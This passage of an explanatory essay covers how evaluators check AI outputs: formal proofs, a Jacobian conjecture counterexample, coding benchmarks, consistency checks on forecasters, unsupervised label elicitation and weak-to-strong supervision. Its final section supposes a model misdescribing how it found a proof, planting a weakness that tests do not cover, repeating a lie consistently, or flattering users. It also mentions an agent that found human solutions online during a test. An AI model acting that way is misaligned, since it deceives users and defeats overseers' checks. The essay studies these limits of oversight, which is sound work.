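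The formal theorem about matrices, stated in Lean, differs from the one in the manuscript. The manuscript allows division and proves that multiplying matrices of any size n ≥ 2 takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method. The Lean statement covers neither division nor this minimum. Maier considers the difference small for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, programs can avoid division without raising the exponent. But anyone who wants to use the explicit minimum has to rely on the manuscript. Unformalised manuscripts carry a real risk of error, and OpenAI withdrew three of them in October after a sign error was found.

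Reading the formal statements takes far less work than refereeing the proofs. For a release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI accepts responsibility for the proofs being correct, although its models generated the arguments.

A proof assistant also can't identify which results are important. On the way to the 9/4 result, OpenAI's model proved that circuits for deciding whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than in proportion to the list's length. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind had only been proportional. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI overlooked the advance until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. People also still write the explanations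 that others learn from. For example, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the faster matrix multiplication method that OpenAI had released in October.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some results are so easy to check that a proof assistant adds little. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo the map.

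In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, which he had found with the model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Its third formula is

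2x − 3x²y − x³z

For the second point this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as it should, and the other formulas take only a little longer to check. A map that sends three points to one place has no inverse. A short calculation also shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture is false.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao calculates that 1,299 coefficients had to cancel to make the determinant constant, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example with the proof assistant Isabelle, but a patient student could have done so on paper. Neither check explains why the example works. Tao wrote his post to understand why, and one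 step still has no geometric explanation that fully satisfies him.

### Running the work

Most useful work can't be proved correct like a theorem, but evaluators can often try it out. For example, when researchers carried out AI-generated research proposals, they found which ones reviewers had overrated. Running software is much quicker than carrying out a research proposal.

Measuring performance can show that an output beats the reference. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, starts with 48 published computer science papers and their released code. Its creators delete the code for each paper's main contribution and ask an AI agent to write something better within five hours, without internet access. The deleted code, which already runs on the paper's own workloads, becomes the reference. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal,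 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks. This score reflects only what the benchmark measures, so code that does well on one paper's workloads might do badly on others or be too tangled to maintain.

Ordinary software tests have the same limitation. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The researchers discarded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. In the rest, it passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

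All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not implement the core of the task correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a task. The submissions that passed the tests had therefore made real progress but still needed work.

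METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainer study mentioned earlier, gives a firmer estimate. Its four maintainers reviewed 296 model-written fixes and 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose fixes maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half the fixes that passed.

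Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may have narrowed the gap.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change, and a solution with any of these faults scores zero. Other solutions earn points from a rubric.

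Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds stricter criteria for thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a good solution fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at the October launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Cognition also held the human solutions to a higher standard. When it reviewed the changes that projects had accepted, it often found subtle problems, and in 80% of tasks the reference now differs from the accepted change. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the project's own version.

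FrontierCode probably comes closer than ordinary tests to measuring what maintainers want, but it does so by relying on their opinions, which they express in criteria written before they have seen any model's solution. As with the doctors' rubrics for medical answers, a solution earns no credit for a strength that the maintainers didn't think to list.

### Answers that contradict each other

We can't check a forecast about the distant future by proving it or running code. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes asking a model several related questions whose true answers must be consistent with each other, even though nobody knows those answers. If the model's answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong.

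Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team has to get through the group stage to win, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Someone who knows nothing about football can see the mistake and profit from it. They pay the forecaster 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Argentina gets through, and charge the forecaster 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Argentina wins. They make at least 10 cents whatever happens.

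| Result for Argentina | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out in the group stage | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Gets through but doesn't win | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| Wins the World Cup | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |

The contradiction doesn't show which forecast is wrong, and both could still be wrong after the forecaster removes it. If the forecaster raises the 40% to 60%, the guaranteed profit disappears, but the true chances might be 10% and 90%. A forecaster who wrongly believed that Argentina had withdrawn would be consistent in answering 0% to both questions.

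Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on four rules. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that something will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities move only one way, as when a sprint record falls | 42.0% | 16.0% |
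| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. Harder rules may therefore still reveal mistakes after a model satisfies the easy ones. Both models are old, so their exact failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

The same method finds mistakes in programs that are better than any person, such as the chess program Leela Chess Zero. No human expert can reliably correct Leela's assessment of a position, but if a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, turning or mirroring the board should not change either player's chances. The researchers tried this on 200,000 positions. In about 180 of them (0.09%), Leela's assessment changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position from a master-level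 game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero.

Such failures become rarer as a program gets stronger, so evaluators have to search harder for them. Letting Leela examine eight times as many possibilities reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no contradictions doesn't mean a model makes no mistakes.

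### Can consistency stand in for accuracy?

Although consistency doesn't prove that forecasts are accurate, more consistent models might still tend to be better forecasters. Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this idea. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee. If a model gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q, the measure is

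violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which the researchers treat as the threshold for failure. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but these probabilities give about 0.057 because the same gap is more serious near certainty. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of these checks.

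The researchers used questions whose outcomes they already knew, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. Across all ten of their checks, models with more violations made less accurate forecasts, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with forecasting error at 0.38 and 0.55. One check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92, while some others were of little use. Consistency can therefore indicate early which model forecasts better, at least among models like those tested.

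Consistency may stop indicating accuracy once developers optimise for it. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on others. In the earlier study, prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut its failures on checks of such pairs from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Even a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several checks, though its answers give no information.

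### Labels from the model itself

Consistency can also help researchers produce training labels without asking people for them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start from the idea that a model has already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness from the text it was trained on. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes unlabelled examples, such as a list of claims, and searches for the set of labels with the highest

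score = α × (sum of log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. On its own, it would reward calling every claim true. The second part prevents this by counting contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. The search works as follows:

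1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and keep the one that scores best.
4. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls, accept the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

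The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. In one test, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model trained with ICM was right 80% of the time, the same as with the true labels. ICM also matched training on correct labels when the task was to judge mathematical solutions or common misconceptions. When the task was to judge which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless, ICM beat training on labels from crowd workers.

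Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, and it did no better than guessing. ICM can draw out a concept that the model already associates with the task, but it can't discover what a particular person wants.

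A less obvious failure can occur when two concepts give nearly the same labels. Suppose a model labels 100 medical claims, and expert opinion is right about 95 of them. Labels that follow expert opinion would differ from labels that follow the truth on only five claims, and both sets could be free of contradictions. If expert opinion were easier for the model to predict, ICM would reproduce the experts' five mistakes. Researchers could notice this only if they knew the right answers from another source. They could calculate the 80% in the blog test because the bloggers had stated their gender.

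In their most practical test, the researchers used ICM, which needs no human labels, to label pairs of chatbot answers. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus produced these scores, so the comparison still depends on a model judge.

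### Learning from a weaker teacher

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* keeps the supervisor but allows for its mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and co-authors at OpenAI trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models on those labels. The small model plays the part of a person who supervises a more capable system. A large model that simply imitated its teacher would also copy the teacher's errors. In most of the experiments it did better than its teacher, probably because the labels pointed it towards a task that it already largely understood. The researchers measured the improvement as

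share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large student model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 72% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when its training was changed to encourage it to trust its own confident answers, although its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2. The student recovered much less of the gap when it was trained as a reward model.

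ICM and weak-to-strong training have different weaknesses. A weak teacher could convey the preference for poems about the sun if its labels favoured those poems clearly more than half the time, whereas ICM receives no information about it. But a teacher who barely beats chance conveys very little. In the blog test, the human labels on the training examples were only 53.8% accurate, and prompting the model with them did not bring out its full ability.

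Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a capable student can learn the pattern. If a teacher approves every confident falsehood, the labels reflect both what sounds convincing and what is true. Burns and co-authors also warned that a large model may imitate people's errors more easily than a small model's errors, because large models learn from so much human writing. Their experiments could therefore make supervision by people look easier than it will be.

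### Honesty and good advice

A model is honest if what it tells people matches what it believes, and none of these checks measures what it believes. A model can produce a valid proof and still misdescribe how it found the proof. A program can pass every test and still contain a weakness that the model planted in behavior the tests don't cover. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help catch lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, but a capable model might repeat the same lie each time. ICM may come closest to measuring belief because it draws on what the model has learned, but that also includes what people usually say.

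Evaluators also can't use these checks to establish whether advice is good, because that depends on what a person wants and what happens after they act. Suppose a model advises someone to leave their job. Evaluators could check what it says about notice periods and ask about the same job in different words to see whether the advice changes, but flattery could pass both checks. They could also wait a year and see how the person is doing, but they couldn't see how that person would have done by staying.

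Fluri and colleagues describe a related problem with predictions that influence their own outcomes. If a model predicts that a bridge will collapse and engineers close and repair it, the bridge stays up. The prediction would then be scored as wrong, although acting on it may have saved lives.
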